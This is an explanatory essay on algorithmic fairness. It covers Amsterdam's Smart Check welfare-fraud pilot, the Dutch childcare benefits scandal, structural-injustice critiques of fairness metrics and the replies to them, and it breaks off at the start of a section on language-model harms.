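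The solutionism trap is the failure to ask whether a tool should exist at all. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives an example from hiring. Journalists tested Retorio, a product that assesses job candidates on video, and found that it scored the same video much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An engineer could equalise such scores across races and sexes, but candidates could still lose jobs because of what appears behind them on video. Vendors of hiring tools advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance.

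The framing argument is the hardest to dispute, because simple arithmetic shows that selective overrides can undo a guarantee. The other four are warnings, which Selbst and colleagues support with examples and analogies but not with estimates of how often each problem occurs. They do not reject technical work, and they describe most contributions to the field as excellent on their own terms. They advise including at least one social element inside the boundary, such as how judges respond to scores, and saying openly which parts of the system a fairness claim covers. Some computer scientists resist even this. Bian and You report that peer reviewers and colleagues have told them that mathematical correctness matters far more than societal considerations, and that such considerations are not a computer scientist's job.

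### How far people follow a score

Whether the framing problem matters in practice depends on what people do with the scores. Selbst and colleagues cite research showing that judges do not follow risk assessments consistently. Some may defer to a score because a number looks rigorous, which is known as automation bias. Others may resist a private company's influence on their court. A judge's response to a new tool may also change once it becomes routine.

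Doctors reviewed the scores of the health algorithm that predicted costs, but corrected little of its bias. Compared with random choice, they increased the share of black patients in the care programme by only about a tenth as much as choosing by predicted illness would have. These are observations from one hospital, and patients could decline a place, so the doctors may not be responsible for all of the shortfall. But the result gives little support to the common assurance that a human in the process will catch a model's bias.

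At the other extreme, the person receiving a score may do little more than pass it on. Schufa, a German credit bureau, sells banks scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Schufa was itself making a decision about the applicant, even though bank staff formally decided on the loan, because a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost every case. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, concludes that a score's legal status depends on its effect on the person who receives it. The court could judge that effect only because it knew how the bank used the scores, which applicants usually have no way to find out.

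One office can therefore treat a score as minor advice while another lets the same score determine the whole decision, and a test of the score alone won't show the difference.

### How Amsterdam built and corrected Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model is an unusually good test of these arguments because the city took precautions that most cities do not and then let outsiders examine the results. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

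When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. An investigation can also delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

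Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that let staff see how it made its predictions. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

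They then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model, in per cent:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
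| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. Fairness measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute, which involved a different country and a different kind of model. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too concerned with efficiency.

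The choice had a consequence that is easy to miss. If p is the share of a group whose applications warrant investigation, then:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. At those base rates, even if the false positive shares were equal, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would be about 30 per cent more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The base rates depend on investigators' judgement, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

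On the city's chosen measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the opposite for applications that had not warranted investigation. The two groups then had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

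The correction had the side effect of substantially widening the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The original model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the correction increased that difference. The city missed this because it had not checked for bias against parents.

The developers also tested the caseworkers for bias, which is rarely done. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

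### What the live pilot showed

For several months in 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision. The city wrote instructions and planned training to discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

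The journalists found that Smart Check flagged more people than the old process, with almost no improvement in the share of cases that deserved attention. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

The city gives a more favourable account. According to openresearch.amsterdam, its research platform, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no comparison group of applications screened the old way over the same months. Data protection law also kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they sent their tests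 to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Chance may account for part of the reversal. If a model wrongly flagged 50 of 800 women and 41 of 800 men, the women's rate would be 22 per cent higher, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The actual counts may have been larger or smaller. The city's word "inconclusive" is therefore a reasonable statistical judgement, but the pilot still failed to show what it was supposed to show.

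In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

### Who drew which lesson

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought based on the results that the system needed about another year of testing and refinement. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about the decision to end the pilot, since the city went back to caseworkers whose choices were biased according to the city's own analysis. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff.

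Welfare recipients had objected long before the pilot. In late 2021 the city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered it discriminatory to use age, and disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said it had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and with officials' distrust of people on benefits.

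The council's complaint about proportionality does not depend on any difference between groups. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the honest applicants. It will flag 97 honest people, about four for every fraud it finds. Equalising the false flags across nationalities would change which honest people are flagged but leave their number much the same. Smart Check looked for more than fraud, including serious mistakes, so its ratio would have been different, but someone would still have to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable.

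Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate the city had asked for advice, thought the project was based on a misunderstanding. He warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for that could do the same to migrant women in certain postcodes. He also doubted that the city should judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He suggested an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

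Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a test of "responsible AI", the audits, consultations and safeguards that companies and governments now recommend, which Amsterdam adopted and still failed. The city council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, saw a political problem and felt that officials were informing the council when they should have been asking it. Despite its many procedures, the city had not settled what kinds of profiling it considered justified.

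### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was so careful partly because of a national scandal over childcare benefits. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of recipients. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

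Accounts differ on how much of this to blame on the algorithm. *The Limits of Ethical AI* treats it as a leading cause, while Amnesty International (2023) calls it discriminatory but says it was only one of the causes. Narayanan mainly blames the lack of procedural protections, since officials accused people based on flawed data without giving them a proper chance to appeal. The law and its enforcement made the damage much worse. Officials applied benefits law so strictly that a family could have to repay a whole year's support because of a small gap in its paperwork, and the courts upheld this for years.

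The risk model helped select whom to investigate, and the rest of the system determined what happened to them. If the model had flagged every nationality at the same rate, the false accusations would have been spread more evenly, but the families would still have faced ruinous demands that they could barely contest. With gentler rules and a working appeals process, the same model would still have discriminated, but a wrong flag might have meant only a few weeks of letters and phone calls.

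Smart Check operated in a less punishing setting. A flag did not automatically lead to rejection, several officials reviewed each case, and the city stopped using it after a few months. But Amsterdam could not set all its own rules. A city spokesperson told the journalists that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

### Bad projects or a limit of technical methods

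A defender of technical methods can reply that these cases show only what happens when people build models badly, and this fits some of them well. Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model that was biased against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch, and the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for such bias. Narayanan, although sceptical of the whole approach, lists several partial successes in repairing or withdrawing biased tools. Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased by sex, and British police changed a risk tool after concern that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

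Smart Check had flaws of its own that a better team might have avoided. More than half of the cases in its training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers in the old process flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data will overestimate how many applications need investigation. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports concluded that this cut-off was too low and that raising it would easily have solved the excess of flags. The training data also came only from people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. The city could have investigated a random sample of applications instead, though it would then have investigated more people who had done nothing wrong.

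Lighthouse Reports considered the reversal of the bias a less straightforward problem than the cut-off, and did not identify a cause. The correction had equalised wrongful flags among earlier applicants, but the equality disappeared when the city used the model on new ones. An engineer can respond with technical methods such as larger tests, continuous monitoring and repeated correction, so the pilot does not prove that a fair model was impossible. It does show that a city's model can pass a serious bias test without the city knowing how it will treat new applicants.

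Better engineering would also have left the main disputes unresolved. When base rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise both the false positive share and the false positive rate, so someone has to decide whose burden counts. Even with a more accurate model, Amsterdam would have had to decide how many needless investigations were acceptable, and whether welfare applicants should face this kind of profiling at all. A failed project proves little about what a good one could achieve, but the Participation Council objected to the project's purpose, and the city could have met all its technical goals without answering that objection.

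If a measured bias was enough to end Smart Check, Amsterdam also had grounds to correct the caseworker process it returned to, which had shown a bias against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

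## The case that algorithmic discrimination is structural

Amsterdam's Participation Council thought the city treated people on benefits unjustly with or without software. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have argued more broadly that algorithmic discrimination comes largely from lasting social arrangements, so repairing a model leaves most of the cause in place. Their case combines claims about how injustice arises, what a social group is and what equal treatment requires, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

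### Injustice without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that a society can wrong people even when nobody in it breaks a rule. In one of her examples, a woman called Sandy becomes homeless because rents are high, landlords want a deposit, and she needs to live within reach of her work in a place that suits her children. No landlord has cheated her and no law bars her from renting. Young called this structural injustice, in which social processes put large groups of people "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while giving others wide opportunities. Most people who sustain these processes are pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules.

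*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies Young's idea to a loan. Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two, lives in a city where a technology company has driven up housing prices. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she cannot afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm allocates with the company's help. After public pressure over housing, the company has made the algorithm satisfy equal opportunity, and Mandy gets the maximum loan. But housing still costs more than she can pay, so she will probably end up deeper in debt.

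The equal opportunity metric does not measure why one group is less able to repay loans than another. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 500 of the women and 700 of the men would repay. If the algorithm approves 80 per cent of the applicants of each sex who would repay, it lends to 400 of these women and 560 of these men, which satisfies equal opportunity exactly. An auditor who uses only that metric could end the audit there. A structural critic would ask why 200 fewer women could afford to repay, and would look for the answer in wages, rents and childcare.

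Mandy's case is less clear-cut than Sandy's because Kasirzadeh treats the company's activities as the key cause of Mandy's trouble, and a company that prices people out of a city may deserve blame in the ordinary way. Young's account is most useful when there is no such company to blame.

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, define AI bias as a form of structural injustice, which exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. Some of their medical examples involve inequalities that arise before anyone has built a model. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects black people. Developers tend to work on problems that have funding and data. A fairness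 audit compares how an existing model treats different groups, so it cannot detect the harm to patients when no one builds a model for their disease.

Three widely read books used specific cases to make similar arguments. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) showed that a dominant search engine returned degrading stereotypes of black women. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) studied automated tools in American social services and argued that they distracted from the failure of the country's approach to poverty. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) argued that apparently neutral technology can reproduce racial hierarchy, and that a statistical disparity may be only a symptom of that hierarchy.

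### Who is responsible

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if that person caused it and knew what they were doing. Both conditions are hard to meet when many people contribute to a model and none of them fully understands or controls its effects. Young proposed that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, and that they can meet this responsibility only by acting together. It concerns what people should do next, and Young meant it to complement ordinary blame.

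How much each person should do depends on their power to change the structure, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise. In Mandy's city, the company has the most power, and property owners have gained from rising prices. Mandy has a strong interest in change and knows first-hand what needs changing, and a tenants' union could organise people like her.

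Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone bears some responsibility for AI bias. They also cite critics of Young. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disputed her separation of responsibility from blame, and others found shared responsibility too vague. The second criticism is serious in practice because people easily neglect a duty they share with almost everyone else.

### From bad actors to bad algorithms

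If harm can arise without a culprit, people who look for a faulty person or part will often miss it. In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) traces the habit of looking for one to American discrimination law. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman argued that the Supreme Court had reduced discrimination to the misconduct of blameworthy individuals. On his account, victims had to isolate the harm that a particular perpetrator had caused, even if correcting that harm alone would make no difference to their lives.

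According to Hoffmann, much technical work replaces the "bad actor" with bad data or a bad algorithm. She objects to researchers saying that bias "sneaks in", as if from outside, because people and institutions actively maintain it. She thinks corporate training in unconscious bias makes the same mistake. Her criticism is a little hard on Barocas and Selbst, whom she quotes, since they attributed much inequality to entrenched routines. But it does apply to a bank that finds a skewed variable in Mandy's loan model, removes it and considers the problem solved.

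Hoffmann identifies two further limits. Courts tended to consider one kind of disadvantage at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw found that courts compared black women's claims with the experience of black men or white women, and so missed discrimination that only black women faced. Discrimination law has also concentrated on a short list of goods, such as rights, opportunities and wealth. Lin and Chen describe a supposedly comprehensive health-tracking app that had no way to record menstruation. The omission implied that women's health was unimportant, even though nobody lost a job or a loan because of it.

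### What a race label records

Every fairness metric requires data on which group each person belongs to. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of ProPublica's reporters how Broward County had decided the race of each defendant in the COMPAS data. He did not know, so the most famous dispute in the field relies on race labels of unknown origin. Police records may rely on what people say about themselves, on other state records or on an officer's impression, and the same person's race can differ between records.

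The best measure of race depends on the question. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the race others perceive is usually the right measure for studying discrimination, while self-identified race is better for studying voting. If a loan officer turned Mandy down in person, her appearance and accent could matter more than the box she ticked on a form. If a model turned her down because of her postcode, the racial make-up of the neighbourhood might matter more than how others see her or how she identifies.

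Racial labels can also change with people's circumstances. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to be classified in a darker category, and people who rose socially in a lighter one. In such cases, the race recorded in the data is partly a result of inequality.

Hanna and colleagues still thought researchers should record race, because it has real effects even though people invented the categories. They rejected a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to have an algorithm derive "race-like" categories from patterns of segregation. They argued that people would still read the new categories as race, and that categories that suit housing might not suit the courts. They advised researchers to explain how they measured race and, where possible, to measure it in several ways.

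### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a more radical objection, directed at causal tests of discrimination. Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the case with two equations:

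department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

In a causal model of university admissions, a researcher can change the applicant's sex while holding the department constant. Any resulting change in admissions is the direct effect of sex, which Pearl treats as intentional discrimination. The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that someone could change one of the model's equations without altering the other.

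Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is modular in this way. They compare it to being Catholic. Attending Mass and accepting the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to measure the effect of Catholicism while holding all such things constant. They argue that, similarly, the fact that fewer women than men apply to study mathematics is part of what it means to be a woman in a society that considers mathematics male.

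They also compare rejecting women with rejecting people who have attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but earlobes do not affect how anyone else treats those applicants. Rejecting women is a distinctive kind of wrong because it belongs to a wider pattern in how women are treated, and a causal diagram leaves out that pattern by representing it as a series of separate effects.

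For example, Mandy's bank might test whether a man with the same wage and savings, also raising two children alone, would get the same loan. Perhaps he would, but far fewer men are in that position, partly because of how society treats women. The test therefore leaves out much of what might make the bank's policy unjust.

This is a good argument against defining discrimination as the direct effect of sex, but a weaker one against using the calculation as a clue. The departmental figures at Berkeley suggested that retraining admissions committees would achieve little, and that a reformer should look at why women applied where they did and how many places those departments had. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept modelling, but they want the diagrams to show the social relations that make up a category. They acknowledge that a separate moral theory has to determine which uses of the category are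 wrong.

### Fairness, equality and power

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe use mathematics to reach a structural conclusion. They observe that most fairness metrics compare people of equal "merit", where merit means whatever the decision-maker wants, such as repayment or productivity. Suppose Mandy's bank could predict repayment perfectly and lent to everyone who would repay. It would approve 500 women and 700 men. All of them would repay, so the bank would satisfy predictive parity, and its error rates would be zero for both sexes. Only a metric that ignores repayment, such as demographic parity, would show the difference between women and men.

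Metrics also leave out what people already have. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, two groups of workers are the same size, and half of each group is qualified. Members of the advantaged group have one unit of income before anyone hires them, and a job adds one unit for anyone who gets it. The government subsidizes the hiring of disadvantaged workers, then abolishes the subsidy.

| Worker | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
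|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, qualified | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unqualified | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, qualified | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unqualified | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, the employer hires every disadvantaged worker but only the qualified advantaged ones. This violates predictive parity, because half of the disadvantaged recruits are unqualified and none of the advantaged ones are. Removing the subsidy restores predictive parity but raises income variance from 3/16 to 1/2. A third limit is that a metric can equalise the averages of two groups while inequality grows within those groups.

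Kasy and Abebe then tested whether fairness and equality also conflict in the COMPAS data. They estimated how being flagged affected time in jail and simulated two alternatives to the actual scores. In one, they lowered every black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. In the other, the scores predicted rearrest perfectly.

| Scenario | Flagged black defendants rearrested | Flagged white defendants rearrested | Average days in jail, black | Average days in jail, white | Gap in days |
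|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% | 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual scores | 64% | 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 |

Using the actual scores instead of the adjusted ones brings the program closer to predictive parity but nearly doubles the racial gap in jail time. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality grows again under perfect prediction, which is true within racial groups, but the gap between the groups hardly changes. The estimates also assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received higher or lower scores essentially at random, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

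Finally, they ask who gets to choose the goal. They propose to measure power by working out whose welfare a set of decisions implicitly favours. Suppose each loan costs a public lender £200. It refuses a tenant who would gain £500 from a loan and approves a homeowner who would gain £250. These decisions promote welfare only if a pound counts for less than 0.4 (200/500) when the tenant gets it and more than 0.8 (200/250) when the homeowner does. They therefore imply that the homeowner's gains matter more, even if the lender never intended this.

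### What structural critics recommend

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) calls the metric-based approach "formal fairness" because it considers only the moment of decision. Its legal counterpart is the principle of treating like cases alike. A college that judges every applicant by the same grade standard satisfies that principle but still reproduces the inequality between their schools. Green instead recommends "substantive fairness", which means reducing both the social disparities that precede a decision and the harm that follows an unfavourable one. For people like Mandy, this could mean cheaper housing before the bank's decision and emergency support if it turns them down.

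Green presents this as an escape from the conflict between fairness metrics, and the arithmetic partly supports him. In the earlier example, the program's flags were equally reliable for two groups, but its false positive rates were 40 and 17 per cent because the base rates were 50 and 30 per cent. If better social conditions cut the higher base rate to 35 per cent, that group's false positive rate would fall to about 22 per cent with no change in the program's reliability. If flagged people were also helped to attend court instead of being jailed, the remaining difference would do less harm. But such reforms take years, and judges still have to decide cases by some standard in the meantime.

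*Algorithmic reparation*, by the sociologist Jenny Davis with Apryl Williams and Michael Yang, goes further by proposing reparation, which it defines as redress for systemic harm that takes account of social categories and why they matter. Davis, Williams and Yang use "algorithmic idealism" to mean the belief that good enough data and mathematics will reveal a meritocracy hidden in society. They think no such meritocracy exists. A reparative lender might therefore offer better terms to groups that banks used to exclude, as part of a wider programme in which those communities had a leading role.

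Davis's description of fairness methods as erasing social differences from a model fits deleting race from the data, but not group-specific cut-offs, which depend on knowing each person's group. The larger obstacle is legal and political. Green notes that US antidiscrimination law would generally bar proposals that give up equally reliable predictions in favour of other measures. Narayanan adds that redistribution is unpopular with the American public. He gives the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in the areas it covered, which Amazon said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how far a retailer should make up for centuries of segregation.

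Sometimes the recommendation is not to build a system at all. Lin and Chen say that developers should assess existing inequalities before deciding whether a system is appropriate, and should involve marginalised groups in choosing which problems to work on. In Mandy's city, this process might lead the company to conclude that evicted tenants need affordable housing more than a loan.

### Whether algorithms are easier to correct than people

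The best-known reply is *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein. It argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove and correct, provided that rules require companies to keep the necessary records and open them to scrutiny. A loan officer who turns down an applicant may not know her own reasons, and nobody can replay her decision with a different applicant. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the goal, change one input and run it again.

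The history of the field partly supports them. Joe Collier found the bias at St George's by entering the same applicant twice, which he could not have done with a selection panel. Narayanan, who doubts the value of most fairness work, agrees that bias is easier to measure in a central automated system than in many scattered human decisions.

Even when a system can be tested in principle, many companies lack the demographic data needed to test it. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* adds that the data people volunteer are often incomplete and that some practitioners guess group membership from proxies. Governments can also make detection harder. In December 2025 the US Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules against discrimination in federally funded programmes, and Banks (2026) reported that the administration had also tried to remove data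 that investigators need.

The argument also covers only discrimination within the decision itself. An investigator could rerun Mandy's application many times without learning why rents rose. Narayanan suspects that ease of measurement helped draw so much attention to algorithms. Still, if the choice is between a biased algorithm and an equally biased loan officer, and investigators have full access, Kleinberg and his co-authors are probably right that the algorithm is easier to fix.

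Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defend accurate prediction on different grounds. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they argue that it is often better to treat people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available, than to impose a fairness metric. Mandy's loan illustrates the harm that worries them, because the metric helped put her in debt. They would agree with Kasirzadeh that the loan was a mistake, but they would want a better estimate of what Mandy could repay. Kasirzadeh would say that a well-judged refusal still leaves her without a home.

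A defender of accurate prediction can answer that housing policy should deal with homelessness and banks should deal with credit. This division of labour is reasonable if someone is working on housing. If nobody is, Kasy and Abebe's simulation gives reason for concern, because it shows that treating people with equal risk equally can coincide with a wider gap in people's outcomes.

### What is left for developers to do

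Another complaint is that structural critique gives engineers nothing they can act on. A developer can't change Mandy's wages or rent by editing code, and being told to change society doesn't help with a release due next week.

Lin and Chen respond with recommendations for each stage of development, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system. Their most convincing example is a 2021 study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues. Black and poorer patients report more pain than others whose X-rays look equally bad to doctors. The researchers suspected a flaw in the grading standard, which was decades old and based mostly on white British patients. They trained a model on a diverse set of X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of doctors' grades. Its predictions accounted for much more of the difference in pain than the doctors' grades did, so the X-rays contained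 signs of disease that the standard had missed.

A social question led to this work, and the solution was a new label and better data. That answers the complaint well, but an engineer who cared only about valid measurement might have done the same, so the two approaches look less opposed than some structural critics suggest. The advice becomes vaguer when the cause lies further from the model, as with Mandy's rent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to define structural injustice more precisely before they can weigh it against other demands on a design.

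### When refusing a tool makes things worse

Declining to build an algorithm leaves the decision with people, who may be more biased. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose screening had failed the city's bias test. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that simulated replacing judges' predictions in bail decisions with an algorithm's. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime, and racial disparities also shrank. If the simulation is roughly right, a court that refuses such a tool keeps people in jail whom it could safely release.

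When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, even though the tool itself was no more biased than the judges had been. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did. A simulation would miss this effect because it assumes that courts will follow the algorithm.

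Comparing an algorithm with judges also assumes that courts should jail people because of predicted risk. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson questioned this by asking survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, by this standard, no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to detain. A court could respond by detaining far fewer people, with or without an algorithm.

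Structural critics also worry that small improvements delay larger ones. Narayanan calls fairness fixes a "bandage for a bandage" when the algorithm already distracts from a broken institution, but he concedes that it is hard to test whether they cause such delay. The case for rejecting an algorithm is therefore strongest when the practice itself is wrong or a realistic alternative exists, and weak when a biased office would carry on as before without it.

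### Attempts to combine the two approaches

Kasirzadeh regards distributive and structural justice as complements, and several researchers have tried to put both into one method. Kasy and Abebe propose an audit that measures a program's effect on inequality in the whole population. The auditor first chooses an outcome, such as income, and a measure of inequality, then estimates:

change in inequality ≈ α × average of [w(x) − w*(x)] × n(x)

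w*(x) and w(x) are the chances that a person with characteristics x gets a favourable decision under the old and new rules, n(x) is the estimated effect of such a decision on inequality, and α is the share of the population that the program covers. If Mandy's bank serves 2 per cent of the city, even a large effect among its applicants will barely change inequality across the city. This supports Young's view that structural change has to be collective, though each company can also use it as an excuse to leave the work to others.

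*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) builds on Kasy and Abebe's work but considers decision-makers whose goal is to reduce inequality. That assumption removes the conflict between the organisation's interests and everyone else's, so the method suits a school authority or a charity better than a bank.

Narayanan would redesign the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", including its goals, staff and appeals. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it to predict more accurately who needs help most. Mandy's city could likewise compare a better loan model with a larger housing budget.

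Ferrara's 2026 thesis combines statistical tests of fairness with an analysis of networks and rankings. For instance, a navigation app that sends everyone along the fastest route can take passing trade away from businesses in particular neighbourhoods, an effect that no test of individual predictions would detect. Ferrara also describes a test for rankings whose inner workings are secret, which checks whether a ranking still depends on a protected trait after allowing for legitimate features such as education. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here, because somebody has to decide which features are legitimate. If Mandy's bank counts savings as legitimate, a model that ranks her last for having none could pass the test.

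## How language models widened the account of harm

Mandy's bank makes one kind of decision, so an auditor can list who got a loan and who repaid it. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same model may draft a job reference, summarise a medical record and advise a student on what to study, and the company that built it often does not know which of these tasks a customer is using it for.

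The fairness metrics from the COMPAS dispute require a group A, an outcome Y and a prediction Ŷ for every person. When a language model writes a job reference, there is no Y, because no later event makes one wording correct. A may also be missing, because chatbot companies often do not know a user's race or sex. The people harmed may never have used the system. For example, if a chatbot makes every surgeon in its stories a man, an auditor can count the surgeons but cannot identify a particular woman who lost a job as a result.

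### Allocative and representational harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach named two kinds of harm in the conference paper *The Problem with Bias*. Allocative harm is the loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or medical care. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, for example through stereotypes or erasure, and can reinforce the group's lower standing even when nobody loses anything measurable. When Google's photo app labelled two black people as gorillas in 2015, it plainly wronged them, although it didn't deny them a job or loan.

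Crawford argued in a lecture in December 2017 that fairness research had concentrated on allocative harm because it is immediate and easy to count, while representational harm is slow and diffuse. Researchers also confused the two. Those who removed the gender direction from word embeddings were changing a representation, but they often did so because they feared that a CV-screening program would favour men.

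Barocas and Wallach later worked with Blodgett and Daumé on *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), which reviewed how 146 papers on bias in language technology used the term. They found that the papers' motives were often vague or inconsistent, that many papers did not explain why the behaviour they measured was wrong, and that the methods matched the motives poorly. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (January 2021) adds in its summary of the review that papers on the same task had different ideas of bias and so proposed different remedies.

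Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also wanted the work to start from how language and social hierarchy affect each other, and from the experience of the people affected. For example, a filter meant to delete rude comments might wrongly delete many written in African American English. A paper that reports only "racial bias" leaves open whether the harm is a lost chance to speak, the suggestion that the dialect is rude, or both. Developers need to know which harm is meant before they can tell whether a fix has worked.

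### Two taxonomies of harm

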